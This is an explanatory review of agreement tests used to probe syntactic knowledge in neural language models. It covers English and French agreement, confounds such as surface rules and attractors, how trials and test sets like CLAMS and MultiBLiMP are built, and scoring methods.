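# Agreement tests of syntactic knowledge in neural language models, and the confounds that weaken them

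## Agreement and why it is used to test for syntax

A language model assigns probabilities to the words of a text. An agreement test uses these probabilities to test whether the model has learned syntax, the system by which a language builds words into phrases and sentences. A researcher gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Only "are" agrees with the subject, "keys", so the model passes the trial if it gives "are" the higher probability. Many researchers have taken a high share of passes, over hundreds or thousands of trials, as evidence that a model has learned syntax. Others have objected that a program with no syntax at all could pass many of the same trials.

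### Number agreement in English

English verbs change form depending on whether their subject is singular or plural, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Linguists call this number agreement. *Broken Agreement* (Bock and Miller, 1991), a study of speakers' mistakes, notes that verbs other than "be" show the difference only in the third person of the present tense ("the boy runs", "the boys run"). But the rule has few exceptions, so speakers seldom disagree about which form is right, which makes agreement convenient for testing.

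In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject is the phrase "the keys to the cabinet". Linguists call "keys" the head of the subject because the phrase refers to keys, and "to the cabinet" only narrows down which ones. The verb agrees in number with the head. In agreement tests, "keys" is the cue and "are" is the target. "Cabinet" is closer to the verb and has the opposite number, but doesn't affect the verb's form. Researchers call such a noun an attractor, after a common error in which the verb agrees with the nearer noun, as in "The time for fun and games are over", a spoken example that Bock and Miller quote.

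The correct rule, in their formulation, is that the verb agrees with the highest noun phrase before it in the same clause, which need not be the nearest. "Highest" refers to position in the tree diagrams linguists draw of sentences. The sentence is at the top and divides into a subject and a verb phrase. The subject divides into "the keys" and "to the cabinet", and "the cabinet" is one level further down, inside "to the cabinet". "The keys" is therefore closer to the verb in the tree, although "the cabinet" is closer in the written sentence.

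A noun phrase can contain another noun phrase, which can contain another, so any number of words can come between cue and target. In "the keys to the cabinet in the hall", "in the hall" modifies "the cabinet", and "the hall" could take a modifier too. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, starts from "The students submit" and inserts "enrolled in the program" before the verb, then "in the Department", then "where my colleague teaches". The verb remains "submit", although three singular nouns now precede it and the last of them has a singular verb of its own. The grammar sets no limit on the length of such sentences, though human memory does in practice.

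### The French past participle

French verbs agree with their subjects much as English verbs do. Researchers have also used the agreement between a French past participle and its direct object as a harder variant of the English test. In the compound past formed with the auxiliary "avoir" (to have), the participle normally keeps one fixed form. But if the direct object comes before the verb, the participle takes the object's gender and number, according to *Accord du participe passé employé avec l'auxiliaire avoir*, a guidance page from Quebec's language office, the OQLF.

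Two sentences from *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017) illustrate the rule. In "La femme qui a vu une souris" (the woman who saw a mouse), the object, "une souris", follows the verb, so the participle stays "vu". In "La femme que votre frère a vue" (the woman that your brother saw), the object, "la femme", comes before the verb, so the participle takes a feminine "-e". All three translation systems compared in the paper produced the right participle in the first sentence, but two wrote "vu" in the second.

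In "Les offres que le directeur a acceptées" (the offers that the director has accepted), the participle "acceptées" is plural because "offres" is plural, but the two words are linked through "que". Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022), in *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, describe this link in terms of two relations. First, "que" is a relative pronoun that stands for "les offres" and takes its number from it. Second, "que" is the direct object of "accepter", although it stands at the front of the relative clause and leaves the usual object position after the verb empty. The participle agrees with the object because the object precedes it. Deriving the right form from the grammar therefore requires recognising "que" as an object and finding the noun it stands for.

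At least the pronoun and the auxiliary always come between the noun and the participle. A subject usually does too, and it can be an attractor, as "directeur" is here. English subjects, by contrast, often stand directly before their verbs. Participle agreement is also rare. It occurred in only 0.35 percent of sentences in the French Wikipedia text on which Li and colleagues trained their models, while nearly every sentence had a verb agreeing with its subject.

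A single French noun can control agreement on both a participle and a main verb. In "ces moments de bonheur que son frère lui a donnés resteront" (these moments of happiness that his brother gave him will remain), "moments" does this for the participle "donnés" and the main verb "resteront". The participle gets its plural through "que", while the main verb gets it directly from "moments", its subject. The two cases look almost alike as strings of words but have quite different structures.

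### What a language model computes

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond, which "is so beautifully ...". A reader would expect "blue", "green" or "clear" next, but not "refrigerator". A language model quantifies such expectations by computing, for each word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next given all the words so far, written P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). Other models, of which BERT is the best known, compute the probability of a hidden word from the words on both sides of it.

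Training uses only text. Tal Linzen's *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) describes a network that has processed "the cat" and computes how likely each word is to come next. The next word in the text is "is", so training adjusts the network's weights to give "is" a higher probability in similar contexts. The network receives no labels marking "cat" as a noun, as singular or as a subject. If the trained network still chooses verb forms as a speaker would, it must have learned something from the word sequences that serves the same purpose as those labels.

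Three types of model appear throughout the literature on agreement. An n-gram model predicts the next word from only the previous n − 1 words, using counts of short word sequences. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes words one at a time and updates an internal state, with learned "gates" that control what the state retains. A transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, computes a weight for each earlier word, however far back, and uses the weights to combine information from those words.

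An n-gram model cannot fully learn agreement, however it is trained. A five-gram model predicts each word from the previous four. After "The keys to the cabinet", those four words include the plural noun "keys", but after "The keys to the cabinet in the hall", they are only "cabinet in the hall". A larger n fails in the same way on longer sentences. LSTMs and transformers do not have such a short fixed window, but they also have no built-in notion of a subject or a phrase, so experiments are needed to find out whether they learn a working equivalent in training.

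### Where the test comes from

Jeffrey Elman used agreement to study small neural networks as early as the late 1980s. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) describes a forerunner of the LSTM that learned to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 23 items. The network received each word as an arbitrary code, so the code for "boys" did not identify it as a plural or a noun. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a plural verb, agreeing with "boys" despite the intervening singular words "Mary" and "chases". However, its record of where it was in a sentence degraded after about three levels of nesting.

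In the same year, Bock and Miller published experiments in which people completed sentence beginnings designed to provoke agreement errors. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg brought the two lines of work together in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), which tested LSTMs on Wikipedia sentences with varying numbers of attractors. Their study revived the test, and others soon applied it to more languages and more types of model. Recent studies still use it. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) puts up to three attractors between subject and verb, and *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a set of test sentences in Quebec French, includes the participle rule.

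Millière (2024) observes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that large language models now hardly ever make grammatical mistakes in the text they generate, but that fluent output alone does not reveal whether a model has structured knowledge of syntax or a very large stock of shallow patterns. For current models, then, whether they pick the right form in an agreement test matters less than what a correct choice is evidence of.

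### From the right form to syntax

Elman regarded his network's success as "prima facie evidence" that it had developed internal representations with abstract structure. Most later work has drawn a similar inference, which has four steps:

1. The structure of the sentence fixes the right form of the target.
2. A rule that uses only the order of the words gives the wrong form in some sentences.
3. The model gives the right form in such sentences.
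4. Therefore the model tracks structure.

The claim that structure determines the verb's form is the least controversial, though it has a few exceptions. British English allows a plural verb after nouns such as "committee", and Linzen and colleagues mention that in some languages, such as Slovenian, a verb can grammatically agree with the nearest phrase. Researchers can avoid these cases when choosing sentences.

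Surface rules, which determine a verb's number from the word sequence without analysing its structure, also fail for English or French as a whole. "Agree with the last noun" produces "The keys to the cabinet is". "Agree with the first noun" gets that sentence right but fails on "According to the neighbours, the key is lost". "Agree with the majority of the nouns" fails on "The keys to the cabinet in the hall are". Because phrases can nest without limit, it is easy to build a sentence that breaks each such rule. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how models generalize from one language to another, uses this point to identify training sentences from which a model could learn the structural rule. It includes sentences with attractors in its count, since a sentence in which every noun has the same number fits both the structural rule and the last-noun rule.

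But a test set is finite, and it may contain few or no sentences on which a given surface rule fails. The last-noun rule gives the right verb form in "The key is on the table", and most sentences are like this one. Linzen reports that 95 percent of the subject-verb pairs in a Wikipedia corpus had no attractor between them, and that only 0.25 percent had three or more. The last-noun rule would therefore score very well on a random sample from that corpus. If a model got the same score, we could not tell whether it was using structure or the rule, because word order would have been misleading in very few of the sentences.

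Researchers can easily overlook ways to pass a syntactic test without representing syntax, as an example outside agreement shows. Lewis and Elman reported in 2001 that a recurrent network could distinguish the correct question "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" from the incorrect "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?". Forming the question correctly seems to require structural knowledge, because a speaker has to move the "is" of the main clause and leave the other in place. But a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the word before it, makes the same distinction. Linzen explains that it can do so because "who is" is a more frequent pair of words than "who crying".

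A confound is a feature of a test that lets a model choose the right form without using the syntactic relation. A test can have a confound whether or not a particular model uses it.

Adding attractors removes one confound but may leave others. In "Les offres que le directeur a acceptées", the last-noun rule fails because "directeur" is singular, but copying the number of the noun just before "que" still gives the correct plural without any knowledge of what an object is. This second rule fails on a sentence like the one about moments of happiness, where the noun before "que" is the singular "bonheur". *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* (2021) found that surface rules of this kind reach high accuracy on agreement tests. So a sentence is hard only for a particular rule, and a tester has to think of the rule before writing a sentence that makes it fail.

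Some confounds are unrelated to word order. In "People from the capital often eat pizza", an example from Linzen and colleagues, only people are plausible eaters, so a model could identify the subject from the meaning of the words. If most targets in a test set are singular, a model that always gives the singular form a higher probability will be right most of the time.

If a model does well on a test set that defeats every proposed surface rule, the conclusion that it tracks structure is still an inference to the best explanation, because the model may combine several partial rules or use one that nobody has listed. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) points to the errors that even large models have made on difficult constructions as a sign that they may be learning narrow rules or increasingly complex heuristics. Elman would reply that we credit people with syntax on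 the same sort of behavioural evidence. That is fair up to a point, but people who have mastered the rule also make attraction errors, so occasional errors do not prove that a model lacks it. The surface-rule explanation becomes less plausible only as test sentences rule out more of these rules, so much depends on how a tester chooses the sentences.

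## Building a trial: the sentence, the prefix and the two forms

Researchers build every trial of an agreement test in much the same way:

1. Find a sentence that contains a cue and a target, such as a subject noun and its verb.
2. Cut the sentence off just before the target. What remains is the prefix.
3. Look up the form of the target that differs from the correct form only in number.
4. Give the model the prefix.
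5. Read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the two forms as the next word.
6. Count the trial as correct if the right form has the higher probability.

The model's accuracy is the percentage of trials that it gets right. Random guessing would give about 50 percent.

### A worked example

Li and colleagues report a model's probabilities for every word of "Les cadeaux que le directeur a acceptés" (the gifts that the director has accepted). The cue is "cadeaux", the target is "acceptés", and the prefix is "Les cadeaux que le directeur a". The competing form is the masculine singular "accepté". Both forms must have the same gender so that the trial tests only number agreement. With the feminine "offres" as the cue, the researcher would compare "acceptées" with "acceptée", not with "accepté".

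The model is a transformer that outputs log-probabilities, where values closer to zero mean higher probabilities. After the prefix, it assigned −5.9 to "acceptés" and −8.3 to "accepté", so it passed the trial. If the logarithms are natural, as they usually are in this field, the gap of 2.4 means the plural was about 11 times as probable as the singular (e^2.4 ≈ 11).

Both forms were improbable, however. The right form got about 0.3 percent of the probability (e^−5.9 ≈ 0.0027), and the wrong form about a tenth of that. The rest went to the other words in the vocabulary, including "reçus" (received) and "déjà" (already), which fit just as well after "the gifts that the director has". The low probabilities are reasonable, because the prefix does not indicate that the director accepted the gifts, and the trial does not test whether a model can guess the verb. But some of the remaining probability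 may go to other participles with the wrong number, which is one reason researchers have proposed other scores.

The sentence is fairly hard because the attractor "directeur" and the auxiliary "a", which comes directly before the target, are both singular. Only the first two words of the prefix are plural.

### Whole sentences and hidden words

Some researchers compare the probabilities of two whole sentences instead of two words. A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each word given the words before it, so the sentence's log-probability is the sum of the words' log-probabilities. In the French example, the six words of the prefix have log-probabilities of −2.8, −9.5, −7.3, −1.8, −6.1 and −3.9, which sum to −31.4. Adding the target gives −37.3 for the plural version and −39.7 for the singular. The gap is still 2.4 because the prefix is the same in both.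 The two methods can give different results only if the sentence continues after the target, because the later words may be more probable after one form than after the other.

Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, compared whole sentences because their test set also covers words such as "ever", where no single word makes the sentence wrong. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a test set for 101 languages, also compared whole sentences, because in many of those languages a verb can come before its subject, and the prefix then doesn't contain the cue. The method may change the result. For verbs that follow a relative clause, an LSTM in Marvin and Linzen's study did no better than chance when whole sentences were compared, but their word-by-word plots show that it typically gave the correct verb a higher probability than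 the incorrect one.

With BERT, the researcher hides the target and leaves the rest of the sentence in place, which makes some trials easier. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The farmers that the lawyer likes smile." The full stop after the hidden verb "smile" may indicate to BERT that the verb belongs to the main clause and should agree with "farmers". A left-to-right model does not have this information, so the two kinds of model do slightly different tasks.

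### What makes an item usable

The singular and plural forms must be spelled differently. Most English past-tense verbs can't be used in the test, because a form like "fell" follows both "the key" and "the keys". In French, "pris" (taken) is both the masculine singular and the masculine plural participle, so "les cadeaux qu'il a pris" can't serve as a trial either.

The "wrong" form also has to be ungrammatical in the sentence being tested. A trial with a subject like "committee" fails this condition because British English allows a plural verb there. Other cases are harder to spot. In "if you have any questions or need", the target is the verb "need", which agrees with "you", and the competing form is "needs". But "needs" is also a plural noun, so "if you have any questions or needs" is grammatical. A model that gives "needs" the higher probability has made no mistake, but the trial counts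 it as an error.

In Turkish, a verb with a plural subject may be plural or singular, so "the boys are walking" can be "oğlanlar yürüyorlar" or "oğlanlar yürüyor". Jumelet and colleagues found that only 16 percent of the verbs that followed a plural subject in annotated Turkish text were plural, compared with 99 percent in Dutch. A model that had learned Turkish well would therefore fail most trials that count only the plural verb as correct.

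French participle agreement can also be ambiguous. In "le disque et le livre qu'il a acheté" (the record and the book that he bought), the participle is singular if he bought only the book and plural ("achetés") if he bought both. *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, the study that introduced the French participle test, leaves out sentences in which the relative clause follows two nouns joined by "et". It also leaves out sentences like "Les offres que Pierre dit que Marie a acceptées" (the offers that Pierre says Marie accepted), where a second clause comes between the noun and the participle.

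#### Vocabulary and tokens

Older models have a fixed list of words, often the 50,000 most frequent in the training text, and replace any word not on it with a single marker for unknown words. If one of the two forms is not on the list, the model has no probability for it. The French study therefore kept only sentences in which every word from the cue to the target was on its models' list.

When Mueller and colleagues tested a multilingual version of BERT, they dropped every item for which its vocabulary lacked one of the two verb forms. For verbs inside an object relative clause, this removed all the items in French, German, Hebrew and Russian. Dropping items can also make the test easier, because the remaining verbs tend to be frequent ones. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM got every simple sentence with "is" or "are" right, but only 60 percent of those with "swims".

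Most current models split rarer words into pieces called tokens, so the two forms of a verb may differ in how many tokens they have. In the models tested in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, "admire" is one token and "admires" is two. The study adds up the log-probabilities of a word's tokens, which correctly gives the log-probability of the whole string. But each extra token can never raise the total. If the longer form consists of the shorter form plus an ending, such as "admire" followed by "s", it can never score higher than the shorter form, because its probability is that of "admire" multiplied by a number no greater than one. Comparing whole sentences solves this problem, since the probability of the word after "admire" then counts too.

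Dividing the total by the number of tokens, which the same study tried as an additional analysis, can instead favour the form with more tokens. Suppose a one-token form has a log-probability of −6, and a two-token form has −6 for its first token and −1 for its second. The sum favours the one-token form (−6 against −7), but the average favours the two-token form (−3.5 against −6), because the end of a word is usually easy to predict from its beginning. The study scored one-token and two-token verbs separately so that this effect could not be confused with the effect of grammatical number.

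Jumelet and colleagues used a regression to find which properties of a trial affect the gap between the two log-probabilities. When the correct form had more tokens than the incorrect one, the gap shrank and the model was more likely to be wrong. How the cue is split into tokens seems to matter less. *Different Tokenization Schemes Lead to Comparable Performance in Spanish Number Agreement* (2024) compared Spanish plural nouns that a model's tokenizer splits in different ways and measured whether the model predicted the matching article. Accuracy was close to 100 percent for every kind of split, with only small differences between them.

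Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, a study of agreement in 29 languages, kept only verbs whose two forms have the same tokens except for the last. The shared tokens then cancel out, as the prefix does, so the trial compares two single tokens. This works cleanly, but it discards many verbs, and the selection is not random because it depends on the tokenizer. They also removed every prompt on which the model gave the wrong form. This suits their aim of finding the parts of a model that produce correct agreement, but the remaining prompts cannot be used to measure the model's accuracy.

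#### How many items

A test set also needs enough items of each kind. The French treebanks (collections of text with grammatical structure marked by hand) contain 45,088 sentences, but only 104 have a participle that agrees with a preceding "que" in the way the French test requires. If a model's true accuracy is 90 percent, its score on 104 trials could easily be anywhere from 84 to 96 percent by chance. About a third of the 104 targets are plural, and on those the range is roughly 80 to 100 percent. Dividing the targets further, for example by number of attractors, would leave groups too small for a useful estimate of accuracy.

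*RuBLiMP* (2024), a test set for Russian, distinguishes five sources of test sentences: templates, translated templates, examples in linguistics publications, treebanks and ordinary text. Most of the evidence on agreement comes from ordinary text, templates and treebanks, and each has different weaknesses.

### Sentences from ordinary text

The French study took 8.6 million French sentences from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older books. Two programs parsed them, labelling each word and marking the grammatical relations between words. Simple rules then selected the sentences in which a noun had a relative clause with "que" as its direct object and "avoir" as its auxiliary. The rules discarded sentences in which the noun and the participle did not match in number and gender. This removes some parsing errors, as well as sentences in which the writer forgot the agreement.

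The resulting set has 68,497 sentences, 65 percent of them with a singular target. An average of five tokens separates the cue from the participle. Li and colleagues later used the same parsed text to build a matching set for subject-verb agreement. It has 27,582 sentences, 70 percent of them singular, in which an object relative clause separates the subject from its verb by 11 tokens on average. This set is smaller because relative clauses modify the object of a sentence more often than its subject.

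To check the extraction, the researchers ran the same procedure on the French treebanks and compared the result with the hand annotation. The procedure found 102 of the 104 sentences. In one of the two it missed, the parser had mistaken the relative pronoun "que" for a conjunction. In the other, "une manière de révolution sur lui-même, qu'il a opérée" (a kind of revolution on himself, which he carried out), the parser had attached the relative clause to "manière" instead of "révolution".

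This is a good result, but it only measures how many suitable sentences the procedure misses, not how many unsuitable ones it includes. Both errors also occurred in sentences with unusual structures. Marvin and Linzen point out that parsing errors become more likely as constructions become more complex, so an automatic procedure is most likely to lose or mislabel the hard sentences, which are the most useful for the test.

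Real text has the advantage of variety, with thousands of different nouns and verbs in combinations that no researcher would have thought of. But the researcher controls very little about the sentences. The proportion of singular targets depends on the French books the sentences come from, many sentences have no attractor, and the words themselves may suggest the right form. Large models may also have seen the sentences in training. Li and colleagues could rule this out because they trained their own models on Wikipedia and tested them on Gutenberg books. This is usually impossible with a model trained on much of the public internet, so *RuBLiMP* removes sentences that were likely to have been in the training data.

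### Sentences from templates

A template is a sentence pattern with slots and a short list of words for each slot. Marvin and Linzen's simplest template has "the", a noun such as "author" or "pilot", and a verb such as "laughs" or "smiles". A program generates every combination, each with the right and the wrong form of the verb. Their full set contains about 350,000 pairs of English sentences. Most test agreement, and the rest test reflexive pronouns ("himself", "themselves") and words like "ever" that need a negation.

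Each construction appears in all four combinations of number: "the farmer near the parent", "the farmer near the parents", "the farmers near the parent" and "the farmers near the parents". Half the targets are therefore singular, and the second noun is an attractor in half the trials. Marvin and Linzen also kept separate word lists for people and things, which prevents sentences like "the apple laughs".

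They tested three models, all trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia: a five-gram model, an LSTM, and an LSTM that also learned to give each word a detailed grammatical label, from a corpus that linguists had annotated. They also recruited 100 people online to choose the better sentence of each pair, and excluded 16 who made more than one mistake on the simplest sentences. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with the target at the end of each example.

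| Construction | Example | Five-gram | LSTM | LSTM with labels | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The author laughs | 79 | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| Embedded sentence | The bankers knew the officer smiles | 79 | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| Short coordination | The senator smiles and laughs | 51 | 90 | 90 | 94 |
| Long coordination | The manager writes in a journal every day and likes | 50 | 61 | 81 | 82 |
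| After a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | 50 | 57 | 69 | 85 |
| After a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile | 50 | 56 | 74 | 88 |
| After an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 50 | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love | 50 | 84 | 89 | 78 |

The five-gram model failed some of the simplest trials because its training text did not contain every combination of noun and verb. When a pair like "author laughs" was missing, the model used only the frequency of the verb form.

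The LSTM's accuracy after a subject relative clause was 56 percent, close to chance, because the model mostly followed the noun nearer the verb. By design, that noun matches the subject in number in half of the trials. Accuracy was 100 percent when both nouns were plural and 89 percent when both were singular. It fell to 30 percent with a plural subject and a singular attractor, as in "the authors that like the security guard laugh", and to 5 percent with a singular subject and a plural attractor.

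Gulordava and colleagues reported 81 percent accuracy for an LSTM on English sentences from a treebank. Marvin and Linzen think their own results differ because their sentences are syntactically harder than those in a fairly small treebank. That seems plausible, and it means that an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a description of the test sentences.

Some later test sets use matched sentences more strictly. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) pairs "The farmer near the clerks knows" with "The farmers near the clerk know" and counts an item as correct only if the model gets both right. A model that always chose the singular would then score zero instead of 50 percent. *Beyond Patching* (2026) studies which parts of a model produce its answers. It takes sentences from BLiMP, another English template set, and changes only the cue,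 which is the number of the subject. The attractor stays the same, as in "These students who loved the Borgias" and "This student who loved the Borgias".

#### The same templates in other languages

Mueller and colleagues extended Marvin and Linzen's agreement sentences to French, German, Hebrew and Russian in a set called CLAMS. Linguistically trained speakers of each language wrote the grammars. They replaced words that a model's vocabulary lacked and dropped constructions that exist only in English, such as relative clauses that omit "that" ("the farmer the parents love").

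LSTMs trained on 80 million tokens of Wikipedia in each language had a mean accuracy, averaged over five training runs, of 77 percent for English, 83 for French, 85 for Russian, 88 for Hebrew and 90 for German. Accuracy on simple sentences was at least 91 percent in every language. After an object relative clause, it was between 52 and 60 percent in four of the languages and 81 percent in German. German articles often show whether a noun is a subject or an object, which may explain part of the difference. If so, translating a template does not keep its difficulty constant, because some languages provide more information about sentence structure than others.

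A single LSTM trained on all five languages scored lower in each language than the LSTM trained on that language alone, by at least three percentage points on average. Multilingual BERT scored between 83 and 100 percent on the English constructions, but only 70 percent in Hebrew and 65 percent in Russian on simple sentences, which contain no attractor. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the vocabulary shared by all its languages, in which Latin script probably dominates.

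These results are for small models from 2018 to 2020, and later models have done much better on the English sentences. Already in 2019, the English version of BERT scored 89 percent after an object relative clause, where Marvin and Linzen's LSTM had scored 50. BERT had an advantage, though, because its input included the words after the verb.

#### What templates leave open

Mueller and colleagues consider this design to rule out memorised sentences and word associations as explanations. The argument is fairly strong for word associations, because every noun appears with every verb that suits it. But templates have regularities of their own. In nearly all the constructions in the table, the cue is the first noun in the sentence, so a model that always agreed with the first noun would score 100 percent on them. This rule fails only on the verb in an embedded sentence and the verb inside an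 object relative clause, and CLAMS does not include the embedded sentences. The LSTMs clearly did not use the rule, since they failed, but the templates give much weaker evidence for a model that scores 100 percent.

A large number of sentences can also make results look more certain than they are. Marvin and Linzen's set has 44,800 sentences for agreement after an object relative clause, but they are all built from the same few dozen words. If a model has trouble with one verb, it will fail hundreds of trials for the same reason. The results may also not hold for other words.

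### Treebanks and inflection dictionaries

MultiBLiMP covers 101 languages, too many for hand-written templates, so Jumelet and colleagues built it automatically from two existing resources. Universal Dependencies is a collection of treebanks that annotate many languages with the same grammatical relations. UniMorph is a dictionary of inflected forms that records, for example, that "walks" is the third person singular present of "walk".

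Their program looks for a noun marked as the subject of a verb. It then checks whether the language requires agreement in that position by counting how often subjects and verbs match in the treebank. For plural subjects that come before the verb, for instance, it tests whether the share of plural verbs is significantly above 90 percent. This step excludes plural subjects in Turkish. Next, the program looks up a form of the verb that differs only in number, person or gender, and swaps it in to make the ungrammatical sentence.

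The last step reduces the set to at most 100 pairs for each condition, such as plural subjects before the verb in Dutch. Uniform random selection would leave mostly easy sentences, so the program favors rare kinds of sentence. It selects each pair with a probability inversely proportional to the product of the relative frequencies of five features. These are the subject's form, the verb's form, the distance between the two, whether the words in between contain only matching nouns, and whether they contain only conflicting nouns. This step cut 1.4 million pairs to 128,321.

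Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models that were current in early 2025. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion did best, both averaging 90.2 percent over all languages. They scored 99.0 and 98.6 percent on English, but 81.1 and 78.3 percent on the 60 percent of languages with the least text on the web. Versions further trained to follow instructions scored about three points lower than the original versions, after allowing for size and model family.

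Much smaller models did surprisingly well. The Goldfish models have 125 million parameters, and each was trained on at most a gigabyte of text in a single language. On the 70 languages in the set that have a Goldfish model, these models averaged 93.8 percent, compared with 92.6 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Conflicting nouns between subject and verb made trials harder, as in earlier work, but greater distance between subject and verb did not.

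The sentences are real and use varied words, and the balancing controls several features that a corpus sample would leave to chance. But the set depends on the quality of each language's annotation, and checking so many languages by hand would have cost too much, so there were only spot checks. The program also kept conditions for which the treebank had too little data to show whether agreement is compulsory. In 14 of the 101 languages, no condition passed the statistical test, and native speakers may accept some of the "wrong" forms there. For French, the set covers participles that agree with their subject after "être", but not those that agree with a preceding object after "avoir".

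By 2026, researchers were treating MultiBLiMP as a test of basic competence. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls it "fairly simple" because the Goldfish models average 95.8 percent on European languages. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a test set for words that need a negation or a similar context, compares its results with MultiBLiMP's for six models tested on both. In Greek, the six averaged 98.6 percent on agreement and 87.5 percent on BLiMPPI. In Icelandic, they averaged 86.4 and 66.7 percent.

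All 42 models in the 2025 study have public weights, partly because a trial needs the probabilities of two particular words. Companies that sell access to a model often return no probabilities, or only those of the few most likely words. Such a list might well leave out "acceptés", which has a probability of 0.3 percent.

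## Scoring a trial

Scoring each trial as right or wrong discards most of the information in the model's probabilities. Researchers have devised other scores from the same probabilities. These scores measure different abilities, so a model can do well on one and poorly on another.

### The margin between the two forms

Let c be the prefix, v₊ the right form of the verb and v₋ the wrong form. The single-pair score is 1 if P(v₊ | c) > P(v₋ | c). The margin is log P(v₊ | c) − log P(v₋ | c). For "Les cadeaux que le directeur a acceptés", the single-pair score is 1 and the margin is 2.4.

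The margin shows how likely the model is to make the error when it generates text. If a program chooses between the two participles in proportion to their probabilities, it picks the wrong one about 8 percent of the time when the margin is 2.4 and almost half the time when the margin is 0.1, though both trials count as correct.

Researchers who study a model's internal parts often need the margin, because switching off one component might reduce it from 5 to 1 without changing the single-pair score. *Beyond Patching* gives the example of the difference between the logits of a correct completion and a contrasting one. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Each completion's log probability is its logit minus an amount that is the same for all completions, so the difference between two logits equals the margin.

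Margins also match people's judgments to some extent. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of GPT-3 with 80 English speakers on sentences from eight constructions. The more probable a sentence was relative to a matched sentence that differed only in the tested feature, the more speakers accepted it. The correlations for the two versions were 0.74 and 0.67.

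The margin also depends on how common the two forms are. If a model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" in most contexts, it may have a large margin after a singular subject even if the subject has little effect on its prediction.

### Many verbs in the same sentence

Each trial tests one verb, chosen by the researcher. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) points out that testing a few hand-picked verbs leaves unclear both whether the model can inflect any given verb correctly in that position and whether the verbs it would actually write there have the right form. The paper proposes a separate score for each ability, and both scores use a long list of verbs, L.

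To measure whether the model can inflect any verb, they compute the single-pair score for every verb in L and take the average. This is the equally weighted score:

Σ 1[P(v₊ | c) > P(v₋ | c)] / (number of verbs in L)

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and Σ adds up the results for all the verbs. To measure what the model would write, they add up probabilities instead. This is the model-weighted score:

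Σ P(v₊ | c) / (Σ P(v₊ | c) + Σ P(v₋ | c))

It is the probability that the verb has the right form, given that the model writes one of the verbs in L.

The table gives invented probabilities for four verbs after "The keys to the cabinet". The other 57 percent of the probability goes to words such as "were" and "in".

| Verb | Plural (right) | Singular (wrong) | Single-pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
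| be | 0.300 | 0.060 | 1 |
| open | 0.040 | 0.020 | 1 |
| rust | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 |
| jingle | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.343 | 0.087 | |

Testing only "be" gives the model a score of 100 percent, and testing only "rust" gives it 0 percent. The equally weighted score is 2/4, or 50 percent. The model-weighted score is 0.343 / 0.430, or about 80 percent, because "be" has most of the probability and the model usually gets it right.

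Newman and colleagues collected 3,562 English verbs and put them into the templates of Marvin and Linzen and of BLiMP. They kept only verbs for which both forms were single items in a model's vocabulary, which left between 980 and 1,265 verbs. The table shows some of their results, in percent, for a large version of BERT and GPT-2 XL, a left-to-right transformer from 2019. The single-pair columns use the few verbs in the original templates.

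| Construction | BERT, single pair | BERT, equally weighted | BERT, model-weighted | GPT-2, single pair | GPT-2, equally weighted | GPT-2, model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| Embedded sentence | 89 | 67 | 92 | 89 | 65 | 96 |
| After a prepositional phrase | 93 | 83 | 91 | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| After a subject relative clause | 84 | 84 | 87 | 97 | 77 | 82 |
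| After an object relative clause | 91 | 88 | 91 | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| BLiMP | 90 | 73 | 81 | 91 | 75 | 82 |

The equally weighted score is almost always lower than the single-pair score, so the hand-picked verbs made the models look more consistent than they were. In embedded sentences such as "The bankers knew the officer smiles", both models got about a third of the verbs wrong. Their model-weighted scores on these sentences were above 90 percent because most of the errors were on verbs the models would rarely have produced.

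The verb list differs between the two models, so the table can't show which model is better. The two new scores aren't directly comparable either. If a model gave the right form 60 percent of each verb's probability, its equally weighted score would be 100 percent and its model-weighted score would be 60 percent.

A few badly chosen verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. For the gap in "The senators that the skater ___ are young", the original templates use "like", "hate" and "love". BERT got "hate" and "love" right but gave "like" a higher probability than "likes". Its most probable verb, though, was "meets", at 20 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for "meet". It also gave the correct forms of "encounter" and "see" higher probabilities than the incorrect forms.

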